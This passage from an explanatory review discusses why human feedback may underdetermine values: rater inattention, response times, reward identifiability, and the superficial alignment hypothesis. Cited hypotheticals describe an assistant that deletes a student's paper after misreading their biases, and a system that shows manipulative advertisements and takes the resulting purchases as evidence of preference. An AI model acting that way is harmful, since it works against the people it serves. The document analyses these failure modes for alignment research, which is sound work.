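Capacity limits can also affect which differences a person can represent. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) considers two agents with different amounts of memory in the same environment. Each agent treats some histories of events as the same because it can't tell them apart. In one simulation, agent A distinguishes 781 classes of history and agent B only 289.

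For B to act as A intends, A must send enough information to separate the histories that B confuses. Suppose B lumps together four situations in which A intends different things, and A can send only one of two messages. At least two of the situations must then share a message, and B can't act correctly in both. Below Nixon's critical rate, every protocol leaves some misunderstanding. When all classes are equally common, this rate is log₂ of the number of A's classes minus log₂ of the number of B's, which here is about 1.4 bits per step.

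The theorem assumes that both agents' classes come from the same history and that B's are a coarser version of A's. To show that a rate just above the threshold is enough, Nixon also assumes that B's actions don't affect what A observes and that successive situations are independent. The simulations were small, with at most 257 states. When the agents visited some situations much more often than others, the necessary rate was up to 19 times lower than the rate calculated from the class counts.

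Nixon presents the critical rate as a floor for RLHF, with the AI as A and the human as B. In those roles, the theorem limits how well an AI can convey its intentions to a person, but preference labels go from the person to the AI. With the human as the sender, the same set-up gives no positive floor, because the AI can already make every distinction the human can. The AI lacks knowledge of the person's values, which the shared history doesn't include. Nixon describes the implications for RLHF as qualitative, since nobody can yet count the classes for a real model or a real person. The argument is more relevant to what raters need to be told, because if a rater can't tell two plans apart, the difference between them can't affect the label unless someone explains it.

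### Differences that raters do not notice

Raters also miss differences that they are perfectly able to understand. Xing's model of this starts from the log-odds of a choice, the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. In the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds equal the reward gap. Xing replaces this with

log-odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the gap a rater would find after processing all the relevant information, and β ≥ 0 measures how much attention the rater pays to it. The default term η covers tendencies unrelated to the gap, such as favouring the first answer or a familiar format.

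The formula comes from the economic theory of *rational inattention*, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of processing information. In the theory's basic version, β is 1 divided by the effort needed to process a unit of information, so raters attend less when checking is harder. Xing treats the formula as a simplified model motivated by the theory, because the theory implies the exact formula only under special conditions.

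Suppose one of two medical answers gives a dangerous dose, and the safe answer is better by 4. With β at 1, raters choose the safe answer 98% of the time. If the error is hard to spot and β is 0.05, they choose it only 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 55% gives a gap of 0.2, so the dangerous answer scores almost as highly as the safe one. If raters also like the dangerous answer's confident tone, with an η of −1, the safe answer gets only 31% of the votes.

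An even split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good or that raters missed a large difference. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". If β and η are both zero, the label is a fair coin toss however large Δ is, so it has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about the reward. A learner that selects evenly split pairs on the assumption that they are informative may use its whole budget on labels like these.

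When attention (β) is low, the information in a label is roughly proportional to β², so halving attention leaves about a quarter of the information. The table below applies this to the annotator from the earlier examples, who faces a gap of 1.1 in either direction and has no default tendency. The last column shows the number of labels needed before the bound for a million value systems can reach zero.

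| Attention (β) | Chance of choosing the better answer | Information per label | Labels before the bound can vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.19 bits | 100 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.052 bits | 360 |
| 0.25 | 57% | 0.013 bits | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.0022 bits | 8,700 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits | never |

Deciding which of two answers is better also takes many more labels as β falls. By Xing's bound, a test that is wrong at most 5% of the time needs at least 3 labels when β is 1 and at least 269 when β is 0.1.

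These calculations assume that the learner knows β and η. If it doesn't, it can't separate them from the reward. Suppose 60% of raters choose A, so the log-odds are 0.41. A could be better by 0.41 with a β of 1, or better by 4.1 with a β of 0.1. B could even be better by 2, with a β of 0.5 and a default of 1.41 in A's favour. Xing proves that any reward function can fit any set of choice probabilities, given the right defaults, so more votes can't show which reward function is correct. If defaults are ruled out, the majority on each pair must favour the better answer whenever raters pay any attention to the difference, but the learner still can't tell how large the difference is.

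Real annotations may reflect both low attention and defaults. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some responses are "non-attitudes", given by people who have no opinion. In two RLHF datasets, the paper found that annotators' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random answers would not lean in any direction, so a default seems to be involved as well. But removing annotators also changes whose values count, which could explain some of the shift.

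### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, a Bradley–Terry model recovers the true rewards on a different scale. Uneven attention can make it rank items wrongly even when the majority is right on every pair. In Xing's example, items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. One version has these figures, with equal numbers of votes on each pair:

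| Pair | True gap | Attention (β) | Votes for the better item | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

This could happen if B and C were summaries with the same outline, so that B's advantage was obvious, while A had a different structure that made it hard to compare with either.

The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 0.4 for A over C. In a Bradley–Terry model, the first two would add up to the third, but here they add up to 2.4. Xing shows that a single score for each option can reproduce the log-odds exactly only if they sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2.

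The best fit misses each of the three vote shares by 13 percentage points. It gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, which puts B ahead of A. B gains because voters readily notice that it is better than C, while they mostly miss A's better quality in both of its comparisons. The scores would be the same even with unlimited votes. The ranking also depends on the choice of questions. If the developer compared A with B three times as often as either other pair, the fitted model would put A first.

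This failure is less fundamental than the inability to separate reward from attention. The votes in the example contain the right order, which anyone could find by counting the majority on each pair. A developer could also use a model that predicts each pair's result without giving every item a single score. Such a model would reproduce the votes but not show how large the true gaps were.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

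Xing looked for this kind of mismatch in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, treating the models as the items. After leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing then divided the variation in the log-odds into a part that one score per model can explain and a *cyclic* part that no set of scores can.

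The cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of this was certain to be sampling noise, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and few had a share as high as the observed one (p = 0.008). This is fairly good evidence that single scores don't describe these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that using single scores loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison.

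Xing concludes that the results are consistent with limited attention but don't establish it as the cause. The votes combine many prompts and many voters, which Xing points out can produce cycles even if everyone pays full attention, and the website chose which models to compare. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. The excess was largest for coding prompts, as one might expect if code is hard to check, but the evidence for coding alone was weak (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics, which fits the attention explanation less well.

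### More time and better assistance

If narrow judgement is the problem, developers could try to widen it by having raters spend more time on each label. This would yield more information per hour if attention rose quickly enough. Suppose a rater has a β of 0.25 after one minute and 0.5 after two. In an hour, sixty one-minute labels would carry 0.8 bits in total, while thirty two-minute labels would carry 1.6. No study described here has measured how β changes with time, so the doubling is only an assumption.

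There is some evidence that time improves judgement. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with enough time generally did better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. But a longer task isn't always more informative, because the format of a question can matter more than the time spent on it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators took a median of 4.73 minutes to score work against an expert-written rubric and 1.92 minutes to make a comparison, but the comparisons were better at recovering differences in quality that the researchers had created.

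AI assistance could direct a rater's attention to what they would otherwise miss. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which raters checked for factual accuracy. Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the human raters search results and quotations raised it further, to 91.3%.

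Raising accuracy from 75.1% to 91.3% would triple the information in a verdict, from 0.19 to 0.57 bits, if accurate and inaccurate sentences were equally common and errors were equally likely on both. Most of that gain comes from the AI, which rated about 85% of the sentences and would supply 0.46 bits alone. Fact-checking also has right answers that a search can find, but it is harder to say what evidence would help someone decide which of two answers is kinder.

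Assistance can also make judgement worse. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, the raters relied on it too much. As raters gained practice, even the plain evidence stopped helping, and assistance that included the AI's opinion became harmful. In the critical-thinking experiment, participants who had enough time and constant access to a language model scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one.

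### Response times as a second signal

Developers could also record how long each choice takes. Psychologists often describe choices with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If v is the strength of the preference and b is the threshold, the chance of choosing the preferred option is 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, but the drift-diffusion model also predicts that stronger preferences produce faster choices.

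Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate the average preference of a varied group. Suppose 75% of people prefer A with a strength of 0.5, 25% prefer B with a strength of 3, and everyone is equally cautious, with a threshold of 1. A gets 55% of the votes, although the average preference favours B by 0.375. The response times reveal the minority's stronger preference, because choices of B are on average about a third faster than choices of A. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together eventually give the correct average, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Using the average as the goal also assumes that strengths of preference are comparable between people.

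The test on real data used 98 people's choices between money now and more money later. Estimates that included response times had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the group's average preference, where 1 means the same direction. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so there was little room for improvement. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites earlier research in which response times substantially reduced the data needed to learn preferences.

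Xing analysed an experiment with known true gaps, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, as the average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Sensitivity to the same gap varied sixfold between participants, which supports the idea that β is uneven. Participants also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar was associated with about the same change in the log-odds of choosing it as a one-step improvement in its angle, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

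The evidence from language-model training is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trains a reward model to predict larger reward gaps for comparisons that the same annotator answered faster. With simulated response times, the method needed only 61–83% as much data to match a Bradley–Terry model. On MultiPref, a real dataset of 227 crowdworkers' preferences between chatbot answers, response times did not help. Annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have obscured the link between speed and strength of preference. Using agreement among each pair's four annotators instead raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3 percentage points. But agreement comes from the same votes as the labels, so it can't distinguish a close pair from one with a hidden difference.

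Response times could distinguish some of these cases. A hurried rater with a fifth of the usual threshold, facing a gap five times as large, makes the same choices as a careful rater in a twenty-fifth of the time, so a developer who saw only the labels would confuse the two. Response times are less likely to expose an error that a careful rater overlooks. In the experiment with the bars, everything relevant was visible on the screen. But someone who reads both medical answers without noticing the wrong dose has no reason to slow down, so their response time, like their label, reflects only the differences they noticed.

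## The view that no amount of feedback settles what people value

Even if raters noticed everything relevant, took as long as they needed and answered as many questions as a developer wanted to ask, their answers could still leave open what they value, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same answers. A target is *identifiable* from a certain kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single it out. If it is not identifiable, several candidates remain however much data the learner collects, and those candidates may imply different actions.

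### Two reward functions on a slippery floor

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give an example that needs only a grid of tiles. A person can steer a robot up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so steering right moves the robot straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. The other directions work the same way, and a robot that leaves one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge. The following numbers fit their description:

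| What the robot does | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Moves diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Moves straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Moves diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Moves straight left | −1 | +1 |

Steering right has an average reward of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under the first function and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Both give an average of −1 for steering left and 0 for steering up or down. Under either function, a person who follows the reward-rational formula with β = 1 steers right 53% of the time, up 20%, down 20% and left 7%. A learner therefore can't tell from these choices which function describes the person's values, however long it watches.

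Then the floor dries, and the robot goes where the person steers it. Moving right is now worth +1 under the first function and −1 under the second. If the learner picked the wrong function, it will drive the robot the opposite way from the one the person wants.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell pointed out this problem in 2000, when they formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every behaviour is optimal, so the zero reward fits whatever a person does.

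According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards both to model how humans and animals learn and to build agents that act successfully. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate observe that a system meant only to imitate an expert doesn't need the expert's real reward function, as long as the inferred one helps it imitate. A system meant to act on someone's values needs that person's real reward function.

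The zero reward is easy to exclude if people make mistakes in the way the reward-rational formula predicts, because it implies that they choose at random. *Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is harder to exclude. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

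Here γ is the *discount rate*, the present value of one unit of reward that arrives a step later. Suppose someone with a γ of 0.9 can walk straight home or stop at a café on the way. A potential of 10 for the café and 0 elsewhere adds 9 to the reward for going in and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving a step later. That loss counts as 9 when they decide whether to go in, so the two changes cancel. An observer can't tell from their route whether they love entering cafés and hate leaving them, or don't care about either.

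*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a standard model of noisily rational behaviour in a fixed environment, the only ambiguities are potential shaping and changes to rewards in cases that never occur. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model, so a better estimation method won't remove it. An extra assumption can remove it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a condition from van der Laan and colleagues that there is a known way of acting whose expected reward is zero in every state. If a developer knew, for example, that standing still was always worth nothing, this would supply one equation for each unknown potential and leave a single answer. But the developer would have to learn this from something other than the person's behaviour.

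### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what a learner could not determine even from unlimited data of various kinds. In the table, an episode is a complete run from a starting state, and "noisy" choices are those that follow the reward-rational formula.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
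|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for events that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Rewards for events that no episode can reach, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which of them are zero |
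| Noisy demonstrations | Rewards for events that no episode can reach, all potential shaping, and shifts of reward among the possible results of an action, as on the slippery floor |
| Perfect demonstrations | At least every change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, because only disagreement shows the size of a reward gap. This advantage depends on people making mistakes exactly as often as the formula predicts. The first row also assumes richer data than ordinary preference labels provide. It includes comparisons between doing something and doing nothing, which fix the zero point that those labels leave open.

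Biases can reveal as much about what a person values as noise can. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing whether to go past a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their choice shows which one it is.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

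An ambiguity matters only if the reward functions that fit the feedback recommend different actions. In the café example they all recommend the same route, so a learner can choose any of them. Similarly, labels that only compare answers to the same prompt leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, but this doesn't matter because a chatbot doesn't choose which prompt to answer.

A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. Skalse and colleagues found that most of these kinds of data are enough to work out an optimal policy in a fixed environment. The exception is error-free comparisons. Suppose people rank three outcomes whose rewards could be 1, 2 and 10 or 1, 9 and 10. The order is the same in both cases, but a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes has an average reward of 5.5, which is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in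 the second.

These reassuring results no longer hold if the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the data leave open how reward divides among an action's possible results, and the chances of those results then change even slightly, the action's average reward in the new environment could be anything. The theorem assumes that reward can vary with an action's result. If reward could depend only on the situation and the action, the two functions in the slippery floor example would be the same. But that restriction is hard to accept, because someone steering a robot usually cares where it ends up.

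Developers can't count on a fixed environment, since people use chatbots for tasks that no rater judged. The table also depends on raters seeing everything they are comparing, and often they don't.

### Planners and rewards

All these results assume that the learner knows how people's values lead to their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if the learner doesn't know this.

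In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

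Their general argument has five steps:

1. A person's behaviour results from a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into choices. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes.
2. Suppose the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Further observation then can't teach it anything.
3. Every possible reward function fits this behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. For instance, the planner could ignore the reward function and always do what the person does.
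4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.
5. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

For the fourth step, Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour are enough to generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Adding a few lines to a program for the behaviour is enough to produce any of these pairs:

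- a planner that ignores rewards, and a reward of zero for everything
- a perfect maximiser, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a perfect minimiser, and a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

Reversing the signs of both the right planner and the right reward function also gives a pair about as simple as the right one. In that account, the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and is extremely bad at getting it.

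The fifth step is a conjecture. A reasonable account has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much, which the behaviour alone doesn't show. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain, for example, why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

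The Bradley–Terry model rules out the reversed explanation, that people tend to vote for what they value less, only by assuming that β is positive. A 75% vote for A fits a gap of 1.1 in A's favour with β at 1 and a gap of 1.1 in B's favour with β at −1 equally well. Xing proved that votes can't separate reward from attention and default tendencies, which is a milder version of the same problem.

One could make a similar argument about simplicity in physics. The history of the universe results from physical laws and starting conditions. A "law" that produced exactly this history whatever the starting conditions were would fit just as well, and it need not take a much longer program. Few people would conclude that physicists can't discover laws. They might conclude instead that simplicity alone is never enough to divide one thing into two parts, and that scientists routinely use other standards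 as well. But a bad division does more damage for human values. Both accounts of physics predict the same events, whereas a system that serves people uses the inferred reward function without the planner. If that function is wrong, the system could work against people even if it had predicted their behaviour perfectly.

### Adding information or adding assumptions

There are several ways to respond. Each requires an assumption, and some also give the learner new evidence.

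| Response | New evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the person in several environments | Choices under other conditions | The person's values and way of planning stay the same |
| Begin with tasks whose goal is known | Choices that show the person's biases | The known goal is the real one, and the biases carry over to other tasks |
| Presume that the person is nearly rational | None | The presumption itself |
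| Use psychological research | Studies of how other people err | This person errs in similar ways |
| Examine how the person makes decisions | Facts about the process behind the choices | The parts of the process mean what they seem to mean |

Watching someone in several environments solves the slippery floor problem, since seeing them on one dry day would be enough. If the person always acts optimally, observing them in every possible environment determines the reward function except for its scale and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues also recommend using several environments, because different kinds of data from a single environment tend to leave similar gaps. Extra environments don't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because their learner already knows what the person would do everywhere.

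They use the term *normative assumption* for an assumption that observation can't supply. They don't think their result is a reason for despair, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The result applies to people too, so this agreement must rest on shared assumptions. A learner might need only a few of these assumptions to work out the rest from data.

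Psychological research gives the learner better models of specific biases. People who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days sometimes reverse that preference once the 30 days have passed, taking $100 immediately rather than waiting a day for $110. A model that allows for this reversal can attribute both choices to the same values. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which more accurate models of bias reduced errors in the inferred reward. But a wrong model of bias can be worse than none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows a month for a paper, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If a learner attributes this to impatience for immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant trying to help might then delete the paper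 so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could work out a person's biases from data. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, moving around small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. A neural network learned to imitate each demonstrator's planning, and the researchers used the network to infer the rewards. They measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by planning with the inferred rewards.

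| How the network modelled the demonstrator | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed they were optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed they were noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned their biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned their biases, starting from a model of an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned their biases without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With the same kind of data, a learner that had done well failed almost completely once it no longer assumed that people are roughly rational. The assumption doesn't have to be very accurate, since most demonstrators were biased, noisy or both.

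Learning the biases also had a drawback. When the demonstrators really were optimal, an exact planning method recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, though they expected better networks to reduce it. They did not test real people, whose biases may vary more from one task to another.

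### Small errors in the observation model

Skalse and Abate proved that a learner can make nearly correct assumptions about a person and still infer a reward function far from the true one. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. A learner that is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate, or about the probabilities of an action's results, can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 from the true reward function.

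The café example shows how this can happen. Suppose the person prefers going straight home to stopping at the café by a margin of 1. Their discount rate is 0.89, but the learner thinks it is 0.90. One reward function that fits their behaviour adds 900 for entering the café and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. At a rate of 0.90, these cancel. At the true rate, the later loss counts as only 890, so stopping at the café gains 10 and becomes the better option by 9. If a system adopted this reward function and someone later corrected the discount rate, it would send the person to the café every time.

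A wrong value of β does not cause this harm in these models, because it only scales the inferred rewards up or down. For the same reason, Xing's examples produced a wrong ranking only when attention was uneven.

The theorems describe the worst case, and the example relies on a very strange reward function. If the learner considered only rewards between −10 and 10, the same error in the discount rate would shift the comparison by about 0.1, too little to change the route. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such strange reward functions might avoid some of the problem, provided the true one isn't ruled out too. Their measure of the distance between reward functions also ignores scale, so reversing a set of preferences counts as the largest possible error even if they are all very weak. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume a small mistake in the observation model is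 harmless without checking how it affects the inferred rewards.

### People who are still learning what they like

Most theories of reward inference also assume that people know their own values from the start. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering they like thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

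Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. One is a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice eventually goes to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who copies the person's last choice has a total shortfall at most 1 greater than the person's. But the observer may never learn anything about the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy every genre equally, and their behaviour is optimal in both cases. They proved that no method can guarantee that the error in the inferred rewards will shrink over time.

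The second kind of learner chooses according to the reward-rational formula, using estimates of their own rewards that become accurate over time. They keep making mistakes, which show how they rank the options besides their favourite. The observer counts how often the learner picks each option and takes logarithms to recover the rewards, up to an added constant. If β is 1 and a viewer eventually chooses thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%, the reward gap between thrillers and horror films is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. If the viewer's first 100 choices were random, the observer would estimate this gap as 0.77 after 200 choices and 1.76 after 10,000, because the random choices become a smaller share of the total.

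When the person's own estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. This result is encouraging for systems that learn from users over long periods, but it requires that the observer know β and that the person eventually learn their own rewards perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider the second condition unrealistic for people with limited reasoning ability. They also leave open how much an observer could gain by acting as well as watching.

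### What questions and experiments could reveal

Asking a question or changing the situation can resolve much of the ambiguity in passive data. On the slippery floor, a developer could ask whether the person prefers the robot to move straight right or diagonally right. Under the first reward function the person has no preference, while under the second they choose the diagonal move 95% of the time (with β at 1). A few dozen answers would show which function is right, even though watching the person steer never could.

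Experiments can also separate some mistakes from preferences. The student who missed the deadline may have underestimated the work or may not have cared about finishing on time. A friend could tell the student how long such papers usually take. If the student then starts the next paper earlier, they probably cared about the deadline and had misjudged the time, assuming they believed the friend. Showing Alice that Bob's hand was weaker than hers would make her motives clearer, because she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win.

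None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann's full argument, because the behaviour in their second step includes every answer a person would give and every reaction they would have to an experiment. If Alice says that she wants the money, an agent that perfectly minimised the opposite of her reward function would say so too. The learner can rule this out only by assuming that people usually move towards their goals rather than away from them. That assumption takes one bit to state, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

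People disagree about which departures from a goal are mistakes. Someone who keeps postponing exercise may value rest or may lack willpower. What they say about this is useful evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's answers about their own values. Examining how someone decides might also help. It would if Alice were a card-playing program that calculated the odds from her cards and ignored Bob's confidence, but an observer would still have to know that a variable called "cards" stood for her cards. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain, so the observer would need a theory of what determines what each one represents.

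An AI system's experiments can also change what they are supposed to measure. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the resulting purchases that they like the products. The advertisements may have changed what people value, so that they are now buying what they want, or they may have made people act against values that stayed the same. Both explanations fit the purchases, and a system that accepts the first has a reason to show more advertisements.

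## The view that feedback only has to select what a model already knows

People can often tell what a stranger wants from a few words, because they share many assumptions about what people value and how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner had none of these assumptions, but a language model may have most of them before it gets any feedback. In pretraining it learns to predict an enormous amount of human text, and it can better predict how people will complain, apologise or bargain if it represents what they care about. If so, feedback only has to pick out which of the things the model already represents should guide its behaviour.

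### How a prior saves bits

If a learner gives the right value system a probability of p, it needs −log₂ p bits to become certain of it. A learner that considers about a million value systems equally likely needs 20 bits. If pretraining has already raised the probability of the right one to 1/8, only 3 bits remain. The last column of the table assumes that the labels come from the annotator who is right 75% of the time and that the information in them doesn't overlap.

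| Starting probability of the right value system | Bits still needed | Labels at 0.19 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 3 | 16 |
| 1/2²⁰ | 20 | 106 |
| 1/2³⁰ | 30 | 159 |

The last row shows that a prior can also hurt. A model whose training text has given the right value system a very low probability needs more feedback than one that starts with all million value systems equally likely.

Three bits can pick out something very complicated. A diner who orders dish number five from a menu of eight gives the kitchen three bits of information, though the recipe may fill a page. This works only if the diner and the kitchen have the same menu. According to theories that tie a signal's content to its use, the number means that dish because the diner and the kitchen share a code.

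The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that the necessary information could be small. The human genome is small, so whatever in it gives rise to human values can't be very complex, and people must get the rest from their surroundings. An AI system with the same starting point and similar data might arrive at similar values. One critic replied that it is hard to say which genes count, since even a thyroid disorder affects people's moods and so the values they express. Developers also don't know what the starting point is. Pretraining gives a model the written products of human values, which may or may not be a good substitute.

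### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got competitive answers to a wide range of prompts. It proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. It also acknowledged that good examples take a lot of effort to write, and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample often led to a weak answer.

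Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how far a shallow change can go. They took base versions of Llama 2 and retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next word or word fragment. The new layer learned to imitate the finished chat model, while the rest of the network stayed as pretraining had left it. These are the results for the smaller model:

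| Version of Llama 2 (7B) | Maths problems solved | Toxicity score | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 0.77 | 34% |
| Trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 0.86 | 42% |
| New final layer only | 14.0% | 0 | 66% |
| Finished chat model | 23.0% | 0 | 68% |

Across two model sizes, the new layer removed all the measured toxicity and recovered an average of 78% of the improvement in truthfulness, but only 58% of the improvement in maths. On one bakery problem, the partly retrained model set out its steps as neatly as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues concluded that alignment is largely but not entirely superficial.

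The toxicity result supports the selection view, because if changing only the last layer was enough, the base model must already have represented the difference between toxic and harmless answers. But "superficial" here means that the change was confined to the last layer, not that the change was small. That layer has about 131 million weights, and it learned from the full output of a model that had already been through alignment training.

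*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks with no short program have one once the program can use a pretrained model. The shortest length can't be computed in general, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on it. The researchers built such programs from compressed training examples, small changes to the weights, or prompts.

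A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the pretrained model OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. None of the three pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6% without help. For a smaller OLMo model, 3,992 bits raised a standard score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. Following detailed instructions took larger programs, and the best scores required about 1.25 megabytes.

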